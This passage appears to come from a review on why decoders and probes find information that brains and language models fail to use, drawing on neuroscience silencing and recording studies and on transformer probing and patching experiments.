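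A signal that is equally clear on correct and incorrect trials is hard to interpret, because the animal may ignore it, a later stage may lose it, or the animal may combine so many neurons that no single one predicts much. *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited* (Gauld, Packer and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case in mice that had to report which side's whiskers had moved more. Neurons in the upper layers of barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, distinguished the sides about equally well whether the mouse was right or wrong, and their choice probabilities were at chance. Yet when the researchers silenced barrel cortex on one side with a drug, the mice did worse on trials involving the opposite whiskers. Neurons in deeper layers, which the researchers did not record, may have carried the choice signal.

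### Intersection information

Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, combined the stimulus, the neural response and the choice in a single measure called *intersection information*. It is the part of a neuron's information about the stimulus that also informs the animal's choice. It is measured in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

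The definition starts from information that two variables share about a third. Let S be the stimulus, R the neural response and C the choice. Write SI(C: S, R) for the information about the choice that one could get from either the stimulus or the response alone. This is not yet the right quantity, because in some cases two unrelated variables can share information about a third. Pica and colleagues therefore also calculate the information about the stimulus that one could get from either the response or the choice, and take the smaller value:

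intersection information = min[SI(C: S, R), SI(S: R, C)].

The result can't exceed the information the response carries about the stimulus, the information it carries about the choice, or the information the stimulus and choice carry about each other. The result is therefore zero if the response carries no information about the stimulus, even if the response strongly affects behavior.

They applied the measure to rats distinguishing textures with their whiskers and to mice reporting whether a sound came from the left or right. In the rats, they separated the timing of spikes within a trial from the number of spikes. The table gives averages per neuron, in thousandths of a bit.

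| Signal | About the stimulus | About the choice | Intersection | Reported share of stimulus information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat touch cortex, spike timing | 9 | 16 | 7 | About 80% |
| Rat touch cortex, spike rate | 8.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | About 30% |
| Mouse auditory cortex | 10 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 24% |
| Mouse posterior parietal cortex | 5 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 73% |

Spike timing and firing rate carried about the same amount of information about the texture, but Pica and colleagues conclude that the rat's brain uses timing much more efficiently than rate. A decoder that used both would therefore have some information that the rat hardly used.

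But the low shares are hard to interpret, because a signal that the animal never uses can still have positive intersection information. Suppose an animal doesn't use a certain neuron, but the neuron's response and the animal's choice each match the stimulus on 80% of trials, with independent errors. The response and the choice will still match each other on 68% of trials, because both tend to match the stimulus. The response carries 0.28 bits about the stimulus and 0.10 bits about the choice, and all 0.10 bits count as intersection information. Judging by this measure, the animal would seem to use about a third of the neuron's information, when it actually uses none.

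For weak signals and two equally common stimuli, this baseline share is approximately (2p − 1)², where p is the proportion of correct choices. The rats were right 76.9% of the time, which gives a baseline of 29%. The 30% for spike rate is therefore about what one would expect if the rats ignored spike rate, while the 80% for timing is far above the baseline. If an animal never made a mistake, the baseline would be 100% and the measure would be useless, so these experiments need a task hard enough to cause errors.

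Pica and colleagues also state that a neural feature with zero intersection information cannot contribute to performance. This claim is too strong for single neurons. The second unit in the earlier two-unit example would have zero intersection information, yet a brain could use it to cancel the first unit's noise and make better choices. Measuring both units together would reveal the benefit.

A high value also does not prove that the neurons cause the choice, because their activity may only reflect that of other neurons that do. Pica and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining the measure with experiments that change neural activity directly.

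### Silencing an area that predicts the choice

Neurons in the monkey's lateral intraparietal area (LIP) had seemed to add up evidence for a decision, since their activity rises gradually as a monkey watches moving dots and rises faster when the motion is clearer. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded neurons in LIP and in MT, the motion-responsive area that Britten and colleagues had studied. They then silenced each area in turn with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing.

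| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Number of silencing sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

Activity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) predicted the monkeys' decisions much better than activity in the middle temporal area (MT), but only silencing MT made the monkeys much worse at judging motion. A researcher relying on choice probability, a measure of how well neural activity predicts an animal's choices, would therefore have picked the wrong area as the one the monkeys needed for the task.

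Katz and colleagues confirmed with electrodes that the drug had silenced the neurons. In another task, where the monkeys could look at either of two targets, the drug made them choose the one on the affected side about 9% less often, so LIP has some influence on where monkeys look. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's decision signals may be feedback from other areas or a by-product of long training.

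However, other areas may take over when one is silenced. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue on one side of the brain in four monkeys. Two judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. This time the monkeys were clearly biased against the target on the affected side. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right on only about 60% of trials where that target was correct, compared with 80% to 100% for the other target.

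The bias faded and was almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons remained silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. Averaging over a whole session or many sessions could therefore miss an effect that was obvious at the start. Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of this compensation and found none, but Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left enough working neurons for the monkeys to adapt faster.

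The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jeurissen and colleagues found a bias toward one side but no consistent loss of sensitivity to the evidence. They could not rule out such a loss, because they silenced LIP on only one side of the brain and the other side also represents the evidence. Katz and colleagues partly addressed this in six further sessions by placing both targets on the affected side, and still saw no clear effect. Most likely, LIP influences which target a monkey favors but isn't essential for judging the motion.

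Silencing can also make an area seem more important than it is. Other areas that depend on its input may malfunction when it goes silent, even if it contributes nothing specific to the task. After silencing MT, Katz and colleagues placed the dots in a part of the screen that the silenced neurons did not cover, and the monkeys performed normally again. Drowsiness from the drug therefore did not explain the impairment. This control doesn't rule out disruption of other areas that process the same part of the visual field.

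*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* compares how well electrical activity in two visual areas predicts a monkey's choice before and after silencing local neurons. If a choice signal remains after those neurons stop spiking, their spikes can't be its source. This helps separate signals that contribute to a decision from signals that arrive from elsewhere.

### Activating neurons with no measurable coding

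Decoding can find information that the brain doesn't use, but it can also miss neurons that affect behavior. Besides silencing barrel cortex, Gauld and colleagues used light to activate small groups of individually chosen neurons there. About 72% of the neurons they recorded in this area showed no significant preference for either side's whiskers. The researchers call these neurons "non-coding", though they may encode something that this task did not involve.

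In each of 52 sessions, the researchers selected two groups of 30 neurons and activated one or the other as the whiskers moved. On average, about 19 of the 30 responded, and most of those were non-coding, meaning they did not encode the whisker movement. Averaged over sessions, the activation had no effect on the mice's choices. But the more non-coding neurons responded, the more the mice favored the whiskers on the side that this part of the cortex serves (a correlation of 0.31). The number of responding neurons that encoded the movement did not predict this bias.

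A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the bias. The activated groups also contained few coding neurons, so the experiment was a poor test of what those neurons do. Still, it is good evidence that later stages respond to neurons that a decoder would not have used.

Mice may not normally use these neurons for the task. Moving the whiskers strongly inhibited them, even while the light was activating them, so they are probably almost silent on an ordinary trial. Activating neurons shows only what their signal can do, so testing whether the brain needs the signal they normally carry requires silencing them.

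### Brackets that a small transformer matches

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy made an early case against assuming that information is useful to a language model because it can be decoded. They found that models encode linguistic properties even when the training task doesn't require them. Later studies intervened on networks simple enough for researchers to know which information the task requires.

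In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer networks to predict strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). A closing bracket has to match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, called the *top of the stack*. *Depth* is the number of brackets still open, and *distance* measures how far apart two brackets are in the nested structure.

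Probes recovered the top of the stack perfectly, but their estimates of depth and distance had correlations of only 0.67 and 0.35 with the true values. Removing the depth and distance probes' directions from the hidden state barely changed accuracy on distant pairs of brackets. Removing the two main distance directions did not lower accuracy, while removing two random directions lowered it by about 20 points.

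To test the top of the stack, Sharma and colleagues blocked the second layer's attention to the matching opening bracket. Accuracy fell by 97 points in larger versions of the task, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked attention to a random position. They conclude that the network depends far more on this attention link than on the directions their probes found.

The stronger claim, that the network uses only the top of the stack, does not follow, because the researchers used different interventions for different features. They removed the directions for depth and distance from the hidden state, but for the top of the stack they blocked a connection. Removing the top-of-stack direction from the hidden state had a much smaller effect than blocking the connection.

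The probes' directions also seem to help the attention module find the right bracket. Attention matches a *query* vector from one position with *key* vectors from others. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points, from nearly 100%. Removing random directions from the queries and keys would be an important comparison, because removing them from the hidden state did so much damage. Still, the result suggests that the network may use the probes' directions to find the bracket and not need them afterward.

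Depth also determines whether the string can end and, at the maximum depth, whether the next bracket must be a closing one. This test could not detect those uses because its accuracy score covers only the *type* of closing bracket, for which depth is irrelevant. Information that is irrelevant to the response a researcher scores can therefore be relevant to other things the network has learned to do.

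The study also found a backup pathway in one network. In a version where the network had to match a verb to its subject, blocking the link between the two words in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four trained networks. The fourth also passed the information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked both routes. A network's weights do not change during such a test, so it cannot adapt gradually as the monkeys did, but an existing second route can still hide the importance of the first.

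### A network that counts objects

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They trained it to count black shapes on a grid, with 1 to 10 shapes per image. The network computes its answer from a separate token, called CLS, that gathers information from the whole image.

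The researchers tested whether the network used this information with *activation patching*, which means copying part of the network's internal state from one run into another. For example, they took an image with two shapes and an image with one, both containing the same square, and copied the square's token from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the copied token represented a shape that was already in the one-shape image.

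A probe could not reliably decode the count from those middle-layer tokens. In the final layers, it could decode the count from the shapes' tokens more than 90% of the time, but copying those tokens no longer changed the answer.

The CLS token showed a similar mismatch. Probes could read the count from it with more than 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention modules between these layers were still writing information from the shapes into the CLS token. If so, they would have overwritten the copied count. The middle-layer CLS token could then contribute to the answer in a normal run even though replacing it has no effect.

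The influential middle-layer tokens may not contain the count itself. Copying one token from an image with three shapes into an image with one raised the answer to 2, but never to 3. The token may carry information that later layers use to work out the count, or it may represent the count in a form that a linear probe can't read. Patching copies everything in the token, so it can't show which. The results come from a single network, although the pattern was similar across 20 pairs of images.

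### Features behind a truth probe

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe and the model rely most on the same parts of a hidden state. They told Gemma 2 9B to give false answers about factual statements, such as statements about which country a city is in. A probe on layer 20 could still separate true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

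The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. The researchers then removed sets of features and counted how many answers changed.

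| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score, allowing for how active they were | 17.6% |
| 16 features that ranked high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1% |
| 16 features that the answer was most sensitive to | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

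The model clearly uses the probe's direction, though the paper's title might suggest otherwise. Selecting features only by their alignment with the probe fails because a well-aligned feature has little effect if it is rarely active. Accounting for activity as well nearly tripled the number of answers that changed.

Removing the 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The model still gave one of these two answers every time, so the changes were not random damage. The features therefore seem to push the model toward saying "True".

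Removing the whole direction left about 82% of answers unchanged, but the model may still have used it for those answers. If the model strongly favored one answer, losing part of the evidence would reduce the logit margin without changing the answer. The hidden state may also contain the same information in other directions. Measuring the change in the margin would detect effects too small to change an answer.

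### Whether unused information explains the decoder-behavior gap

Task-irrelevant encoding easily explains why a probe can find nesting depth in a network that only has to name the right bracket. It is a weaker explanation when the probe finds the correct answer, which is relevant to the task by definition. Saying that the model has the answer but doesn't use it only restates what needs explaining, so a full explanation must also include why the model doesn't use it.

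The bracket and counting networks don't show that unused information causes a gap, because both were almost perfect at their tasks. The counting network's final-layer tokens contained a spare copy of an answer the network already gave correctly. A spare copy can produce a gap only if it is more accurate than the information that reaches the output.

In some language models, the output clearly uses the information that the probe decodes. In Villuri and colleagues' smallest model, the d-prime along the model's own readout direction was about three-quarters of the probe's. If the model had not used the information about validity, this d-prime would have been close to zero. The model used the information inefficiently, so it would be inaccurate to call the information task-irrelevant.

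This explanation works better when the model's task differs from the researcher's. A language model learns to continue text, and the most likely continuation may be a common mistake. Information about what is true could then help the model predict other parts of the text without determining this answer. Gekhman and colleagues' probe may also have relied on information that does not determine the model's answers. The probe scored an answer the model had already read, and signals that form while a model reads an answer may not be available when it has to produce one.

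Tiwari and colleagues' model is an extreme case because they instructed it to answer falsely. Only 40% of its answers were factually correct, although the probe separated true from false almost perfectly. The model needs to know what is true to avoid saying it, so the low accuracy is not a failure to use knowledge. The model also followed the instruction poorly, answering "True" to 710 of the 800 statements.

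Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly, such as those of Ashuach and colleagues, may also rely on information that the model encodes but doesn't use for the task. A model can encode a question's difficulty because the wording suggests it, without using it to choose an answer. A probe may then predict errors well even if the hidden state contains no better answer than the one the model gives.

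To help separate these cases, researchers could strengthen the probe's signal for the correct answer on questions the model gets wrong, and compare the effect with that of a random signal of the same size. If only the probe's signal raised accuracy, later layers would be able to use the information but would normally receive too little of it or give it too little weight. If nothing changed, the signal might not reach the output, or another part of the model might override it.

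## Information that does not reach the stage where the answer is formed

A brain area can contain the correct answer while the next area receives little or none of it. A decoder reading the first area would then be more accurate than the animal, even if later areas made the best use of what they received. Similarly, a language model can fail to use a fact that it works out at one token position but needs at another, or that it works out only after the layers able to use it have run.

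### Patterns that one brain area does not pass on

Suppose two neurons each fire 10 spikes on a typical trial, and the next area receives only their sum. If a new stimulus makes the first neuron fire 4 more spikes and the second 4 fewer, the sum stays at 20, so the next area cannot detect the change. The table compares this change with two others. Each neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 spikes, and accuracy is for telling the new stimulus from the old one.

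| Change in the two neurons | New sum | Accuracy from both neurons | Best accuracy from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 and −4 | 20 | 92% | 50% |
| +4 and −3 | 21 | 89% | 57% |
| +4 and +4 | 28 | 92% | 92% |

Neuroscientists call the first change *output-null* because it does not alter the output. Larger populations allow more such changes. If the next area receives 10 weighted sums of the activity of 100 neurons, their activity can vary in at least 90 independent ways without affecting that area.

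Neurons in a monkey's motor cortex change their firing well before the arm moves. In *Cortical activity in the null space*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) proposed that these early changes cancel out in the sums that drive the muscles, which would help explain how an animal can prepare a movement while keeping still. They found that preparatory activity mostly followed patterns that cancel out in this way.

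Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, offer an alternative to cancellation. They studied a frontal area that helps monkeys' eyes follow a moving target. Preparatory changes in firing there predicted the eye movement that followed, which they count as evidence against the output-null account. They propose that the area's output sets how strongly visual motion drives the eyes. While the target is still, there is no motion to amplify, so the eyes don't move.

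Between sensory areas, the best-known evidence comes from a 2019 study by the team of João Semedo, Adam Kohn, Byron Yu and Christian Machens, described in the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019). The team recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) and the next visual area (V2) simultaneously while repeatedly showing the same image. They then looked for the weighted sums of V1 activity that best predicted the fluctuations in V2.

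A few sums of V1 activity were enough to predict activity in V2. The team called them a *communication subspace*, and V1 activity outside it was unrelated to activity in V2. The largest fluctuations in V1 were not necessarily the ones that V2 shared. The restriction to a few sums did not apply when the team used one group of V1 neurons to predict another. A circuit model in *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* reproduces this difference, with fewer dimensions linking V1 to V2 than linking neurons within V1.

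Semedo's team analyzed fluctuations around a fixed image, so the study doesn't show which information about the image stays in V1. It also relies on correlations, which could partly reflect input that both areas receive from elsewhere. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, tested influence between areas directly by briefly silencing one of two visual areas in mice while recording from the other. Each area affected the other, but which neurons it affected changed within a tenth of a second. A single set of weights fitted to a whole trial may therefore average over several channels.

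Stringer and colleagues found a very large gap in mice between the precision of their decoder and the precision of the animals' behavior. The decoder was almost as precise in higher visual areas as in V1, so the mice must lose the information further along. A limit on how much information leaves V1 therefore probably does not explain the gap.

### How a task rule changes what passes

Yu suggests that a brain area could have a separate communication subspace for each area it projects to, sending color to one and motion to another. The brain might also change which information passes between areas depending on the task.

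In *Rule-based modulation of a sensorimotor transformation across cortical areas*, Chang, Finkel and colleagues (2024) trained mice to switch between two rules. Under one rule, the mice had to lick right when something moved a whisker and ignore a flash of light. Under the other, they had to lick left for the light and ignore the touch. The mice responded correctly about 75% of the time under both rules.

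The researchers compared correct responses to the same touch under the two rules. In two touch areas and two motor areas, between 18% and 33% of neurons responded differently, and most of these responded more strongly when the touch was relevant. The comparison used only the first 150 milliseconds, before 97% of licks began, so movement explains little of the difference, though preparation to lick may explain some of it.

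The rule was decodable in the last 100 milliseconds before the stimulus, with a typical accuracy of 68% to 70% in the motor areas and about 61% in the touch areas. When Chang and colleagues disrupted activity in the motor areas with light during this period, the mice became worse at detecting touch under the rule that required it. The state of the receiving area therefore seems to affect whether a signal has any influence, although the disruption may also have made the motor areas less responsive in general.

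The sending area could control the flow too. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* models this in the rat's auditory and prefrontal cortex, where signals about the context change how strongly auditory neurons respond. In the two-neuron example, doubling the first neuron's response turns a change of +4 and −4 into +8 and −4, so the sum now rises by 4. The researchers built the connections between the model's two areas by hand, so the model shows that the mechanism is possible but not that rats use it.

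If the wrong activity patterns reach the receiving area at the wrong moment, the animal should make a mistake even though the sending area has the right information. Kohn asked in 2019 whether activity on error trials is poorly aligned with the communication subspace, the set of patterns that pass from one area to the other. Answering this would require recording from both areas during a task in which the animal makes enough mistakes to analyze.

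### Position and depth in a language model

In a language model, a hidden state can influence other token positions only through attention, and only later ones. Because each layer's attention operates on the previous layer's output, a fact that first appears in layer 20 of a 32-layer model can reach another position in layer 21 at the earliest. That leaves 12 layers for the transfer and any computation that depends on it. Brain areas can exchange signals for as long as a decision takes, but a standard language model gets another pass only by writing a token, which then enters at the first layer.

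Attention also limits how much information moves between positions. In Llama 3 8B, a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, but each layer's attention module passes at most 1,024 weighted sums of them to other positions. A probe can use all 4,096, so it can detect patterns that are output-null for that module. Other layers use different sums, so the next layer may still pass on a pattern that this one does not.

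### Intermediate answers that arrive late

To complete the phrase "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon before it can recall Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected such prompts and focused on those where a model could produce each fact separately but failed to combine them. To find where "John Lennon" appeared in the model, they copied hidden states into a second prompt that led the model to describe what each state encoded.

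With Llama 3 8B, this method recovered the intermediate answer at the end of "Imagine" for 46% of questions, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. But the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed, which fits the idea that the model runs out of suitable layers. The evidence across all six models is weak, however, because the delay appeared in only four and was tiny in one of those.

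Biran and colleagues then took a hidden state from a later layer and put it back into an earlier one at the same position, which gave the model extra layers to finish the computation. This *back-patching* could fix up to 66% of failures. A question counted as fixed if any of the many combinations of layers produced the right answer, so 66% is an upper limit on what more depth would achieve.

*Back Attention* (2025) partly supports the same explanation. In the failures it examined, later positions picked up the intermediate answer at layer 28, when only layers 28 to 31 remained. Much of the knowledge needed for the second step was in earlier layers, starting around layer 20. The late transfer also made the model more likely to output the intermediate answer itself, so it might give "John Lennon" as the spouse. The second step begins at different layers in different models, and *Why Knowing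 Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) places it just after layer 5 in the network it studied.

Longer questions don't follow this order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was decodable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate answer was decodable at the subject's position only from layer 5.6. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention modules select among them. If so, failures on long questions may come from weak recall or poor selection rather than a late intermediate step. They found no such reversal on two-step questions, so their results don't contradict the original explanation for those questions.

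Images provide a clearer case of late arrival. To answer a question about a pictured glacier, a model has to recognize the glacier and then recall a fact about it. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models that accept images with the text-only models they were built from, or with the same model given the name in text. It included only questions where the model had correctly identified what was in the picture. Of the 14 models, 11 recalled fewer facts from a picture than from a name. LLaVA-1.5-13B got 28% right from pictures, compared with 44% for the text-only model it was built from.

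Text models recall facts about a named thing largely in their early feed-forward networks. In three LLaVA models with large losses, linear probes could barely identify the pictured object in early layers, and their accuracy rose sharply only from the middle layers on. In two models with little or no loss, probes did well throughout.

Venhoff and colleagues then copied the outputs of the early feed-forward networks from the text-only models into the LLaVA models. This repaired 35% of the failures, compared with 16% when the same outputs were copied to random positions, so the missing early recall causes some of the errors. Back-patching, which moves the model's own late result to an earlier layer, repaired only 13%. If timing alone explained the failures, it should have repaired more. The late state may not represent the object in a form that the early layers can use.

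Writing out the reasoning avoids both problems, because the object's name becomes a token and passes through the early layers like any other word. This raised Pixtral-Large's score from 56% to 71%, close to the 72% of its text-only counterpart. It didn't help every model, and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%.

### A word that the model fails to copy

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, tested the much simpler skill of repeating a word from earlier in the prompt. A typical prompt assigns "apple" to KEY1 and, after some filler, "banana" to KEY2. After more filler, the model has to give the word for KEY1. The filler repeats the wrong word 12 times. Karim and colleagues call a wrong answer a *procedural hallucination*, because the prompt contains everything the model needs and the model only has to follow the procedure.

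They divide the task into stages and treat Stage 1, encoding the right word, as having succeeded. In a Stage 2A failure, the model outputs something, such as punctuation, that isn't one of about 50 candidate words. In a Stage 2B failure, it outputs the wrong candidate.

With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right 20% of the time, and 64% of its errors were Stage 2B failures. On those errors, a linear probe on the last layer at the answer position identified the right word 74% of the time, compared with 2% expected from guessing among 50 words. With 512 tokens of filler, the model was never right, and the probe's accuracy was 39%.

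The comparison with 2% makes the probe look better than it should. A probe that could identify the two assigned words but not match them to their keys would still be right half the time by guessing. The right word also always came first and appeared far less often than the wrong one, so the probe could have learned to pick the rarer word. Asking for KEY2 on half the trials would test whether the hidden state links "apple" to KEY1.

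If the probe's result holds up, the word reached the answer position late, since the probe was right only 8% of the time at layer 18 of 36. Patching also points to a late transfer. Karim and colleagues copied activations from runs with random filler, where the model answered correctly, into runs where it failed. Copying the attention output of a single late layer restored up to 18% of the lost logit margin in one Qwen model and 36% in a Gemma model. So in the failed runs, late attention modules were bringing in too little of the right word or too much of the wrong one.

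Karim and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the late feed-forward networks also cause the error. In the last layers, replacing feed-forward outputs with those from a successful run mostly lowered the margin further. If the original outputs had caused the error, replacing them should have raised the margin.

Restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 at a filler length of 1,024. The model can therefore output the word when it is nearby. But restating also makes the right word more frequent, so the shorter distance may not explain the whole gain. Repeating "apple" without linking it to KEY1 would help separate the two effects.

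### Correct facts that the model does not combine

Sometimes the parts of an answer are present, but the answer itself may never form. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed vision-language models a grid of cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, color, type and compatible items. The model had to choose the one set of items that satisfied every limit.

Eight cards allow 56 possible sets of three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about the individual cards correctly for 362 of 400 grids, yet it chose the right set for only 5.8% of those. Larger models did better but still failed on most grids. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when shown them one at a time, but chose the right set only 19.75% of the time. When the researchers described the three cards instead of asking which ones fitted, four models named them correctly 66% to 98% of the time,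 so finding the cards was not the main difficulty.

Dai and colleagues trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether a given card belonged to the right set. With eight cards shown as an image, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.73, well above chance but too low to pick out the whole set reliably. Some of this signal may come from single facts about a card, since a cheap, light item is more likely to fit the budget. Dai and colleagues don't take the probes as evidence that the model had solved the problem internally. The failure here is in computing the answer from the facts, rather than in outputting an answer already computed.

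Their patching experiment concerns a narrower kind of failure. They changed one card outside the right set to make it tempting but incompatible, and kept the cases where this turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They then copied the hidden states at every prompt position from the original run into the altered run, one layer at a time. For 99 four-card cases on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose 36 layers they number from 0, the results were:

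| Layer | Failures fixed with states from the original grid | Failures fixed with states from an unrelated grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 0% |
| 24 | 88% | 0% |
| 27 | 3% | 2% |

Success at layer 0 is expected, because copying all the states there is almost the same as showing the model the original picture. The sharp drop after layer 24 is more informative. The researchers did not replace states at the positions where the model writes its answer, and by layer 27 the information needed for the answer had probably already moved from the prompt to those positions. Correcting the prompt states after that has almost no effect on the answer.

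At layer 24, the relevant information was spread across the prompt. Copying only the image positions fixed 37 percentage points more failures than copying from an unrelated grid, and copying only the text positions fixed 36 points more. Copying everything fixed 88 points more, so some failures could be fixed only by copying both. A probe on just one group could miss part of the information required to fix a failure.

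### Separating a missing signal from a poor readout

One test of whether a signal arrives is to decode it where the next step happens. In Khoshnoodi and Bargal's video task, the signal had clearly arrived, because they decoded it from the final hidden state, when only the unembedding was left. A negative result is less conclusive, because a token can affect the answer even when a linear probe can't decode the relevant information from it, as in Huang and Chang's counting network.

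The stronger test is to supply the signal and see whether the answer improves. In a brain, this would mean recreating the activity of a correct trial in the receiving area. Researchers are far from being able to do this. Gauld and colleagues, for example, activated only about 19 chosen neurons at a time. In a language model, patching can exactly reproduce the activations from a correct run.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested whether models could use facts they had learned through fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. After learning, for example, that a person is now a citizen of Japan, models could name the country 97% to 100% of the time. But when asked for the head of state of that person's country, they were right only about 30% of the time. In a quarter to a half of their errors, they answered with the country itself.

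Shi first used an unaltered model to find out when the second step takes in its input. Shi inserted the model's own representation of the right country at the end of the phrase describing that country. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy when done somewhere in layers 2 to 10, but had no benefit in late layers. Whether the same information helps can therefore depend on when it arrives, which a poor readout of the final state would not explain.

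Shi then made the same replacement in the fine-tuned models, using fill-in-the-blank questions:

| State at the intermediate answer (Qwen2.5-7B) | Two-step accuracy |
|---|---|
| As fine-tuning left it | 21–28% |
| Replaced with the right entity | 54–55% |
| Replaced with the old or an unrelated entity | At most 20% |

The second step worked much better once it had the right input, so the input had been missing. Merely disturbing the state did not help (last row). Shi also trained models to produce the right representation at that position while they learned the new fact. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on two-step questions from 30% to 71%, above its 54% on facts it had already learned.

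Replacing the state put the right entity in place, but about 45% of the fine-tuned models' answers were still wrong, even though the original models correctly answered 86% to 91% of the questions about the second facts when Shi asked them directly. These errors must arise after the intermediate answer has arrived.

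## Readouts that weigh the signal badly

A signal can arrive in time and still have too little effect if the next stage weights the activity carrying it incorrectly. In the earlier two-unit example, an animal that read only the first unit used 36% of the available information. Researchers infer an animal's weights from how its neurons and choices vary together. They study the layers of a language model in much the same way, because only the model's last step is a simple weighted sum.

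### Stimulus and choice axes

The activity of 100 neurons at one moment is a point in a space with 100 dimensions, and a linear decoder's weights are a direction in that space. Training a decoder to tell two stimuli apart gives the *stimulus axis*, and training one on the same activity to predict the animal's choice gives the *choice axis*. If the brain weighs its neurons as well as possible, the two axes should line up, so a large angle between them suggests a bad readout.

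The angle can also be large because researchers have estimated the axes poorly. If each estimate is 60 degrees from the true axis, which can happen with many neurons and few trials, two independent estimates of the *same* axis will typically be about 76 degrees apart.

Noise correlations can also make the angle between two readouts a misleading measure of their similarity. In the two-unit example, reading only the first unit and reading only the second are at right angles, yet their outputs have a correlation of 0.8. Correlating the outputs of two readouts over repeated showings of one stimulus is more informative. If one of them is the best possible readout, the square of this correlation is the other's efficiency. Reading only the first unit has a correlation of 0.6 with the best readout, which gives the 36% efficiency above.

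### The test of optimal reading

*Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* describes a test that needs neither axis. The test relies on the rule that more informative neurons have larger choice correlations if the brain reads them optimally.

The proof is short. The best weights are S⁻¹m, where *m* lists the mean differences and *S* is the noise covariance. The covariance between neuron *k* and the weighted sum is the *k*th entry of S·S⁻¹m, which is just *m*ₖ. The standard deviation of the sum is √(mᵀS⁻¹m), which is also the d-prime of an animal that reads optimally. Dividing the covariance by this number and by the neuron's own standard deviation gives

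choice correlation = neuron's d-prime / animal's d-prime.

The test does not require the noise correlations, so researchers can record the neurons one at a time. The table shows the test applied to the two-unit example.

| What the animal reads | Animal's d-prime | First unit: predicted and actual correlation | Second unit: predicted and actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 1.67 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0, 0 |
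| First unit alone | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0, 0.80 |
| Equal weights | 0.53 | 1.90, 0.95 | 0, 0.95 |

Only the optimal weights pass the test for both units. If the animal reads the first unit alone, the second unit fails because it predicts choices without carrying any information about the stimulus. The predicted correlation of 1.90 is impossible, since a correlation can't exceed 1. It arises because the first unit is more sensitive than the animal, which can't happen when the readout is optimal.

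A poor readout can still pass the test if information-limiting noise causes most of the animal's errors. The study uses this fact to estimate the readout's efficiency from the slope of actual choice correlations plotted against predicted ones. The slope is roughly the share of the variance in the animal's estimate that comes from limiting noise. With a slope of 1, better weights would reduce the variance by almost nothing, while with a slope of 0.5 they could halve it.

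The test also covers tasks that a weighted sum of neural responses cannot solve. For example, a neuron might respond positively to a white-on-black edge at its preferred angle and negatively to a black-on-white one. If both kinds of edge are equally common, the neuron's average response is the same at every angle. The square of its response still depends on the angle, so a brain could square the responses before summing them with weights. The same formula then predicts how strongly each squared response should correlate with the choice.

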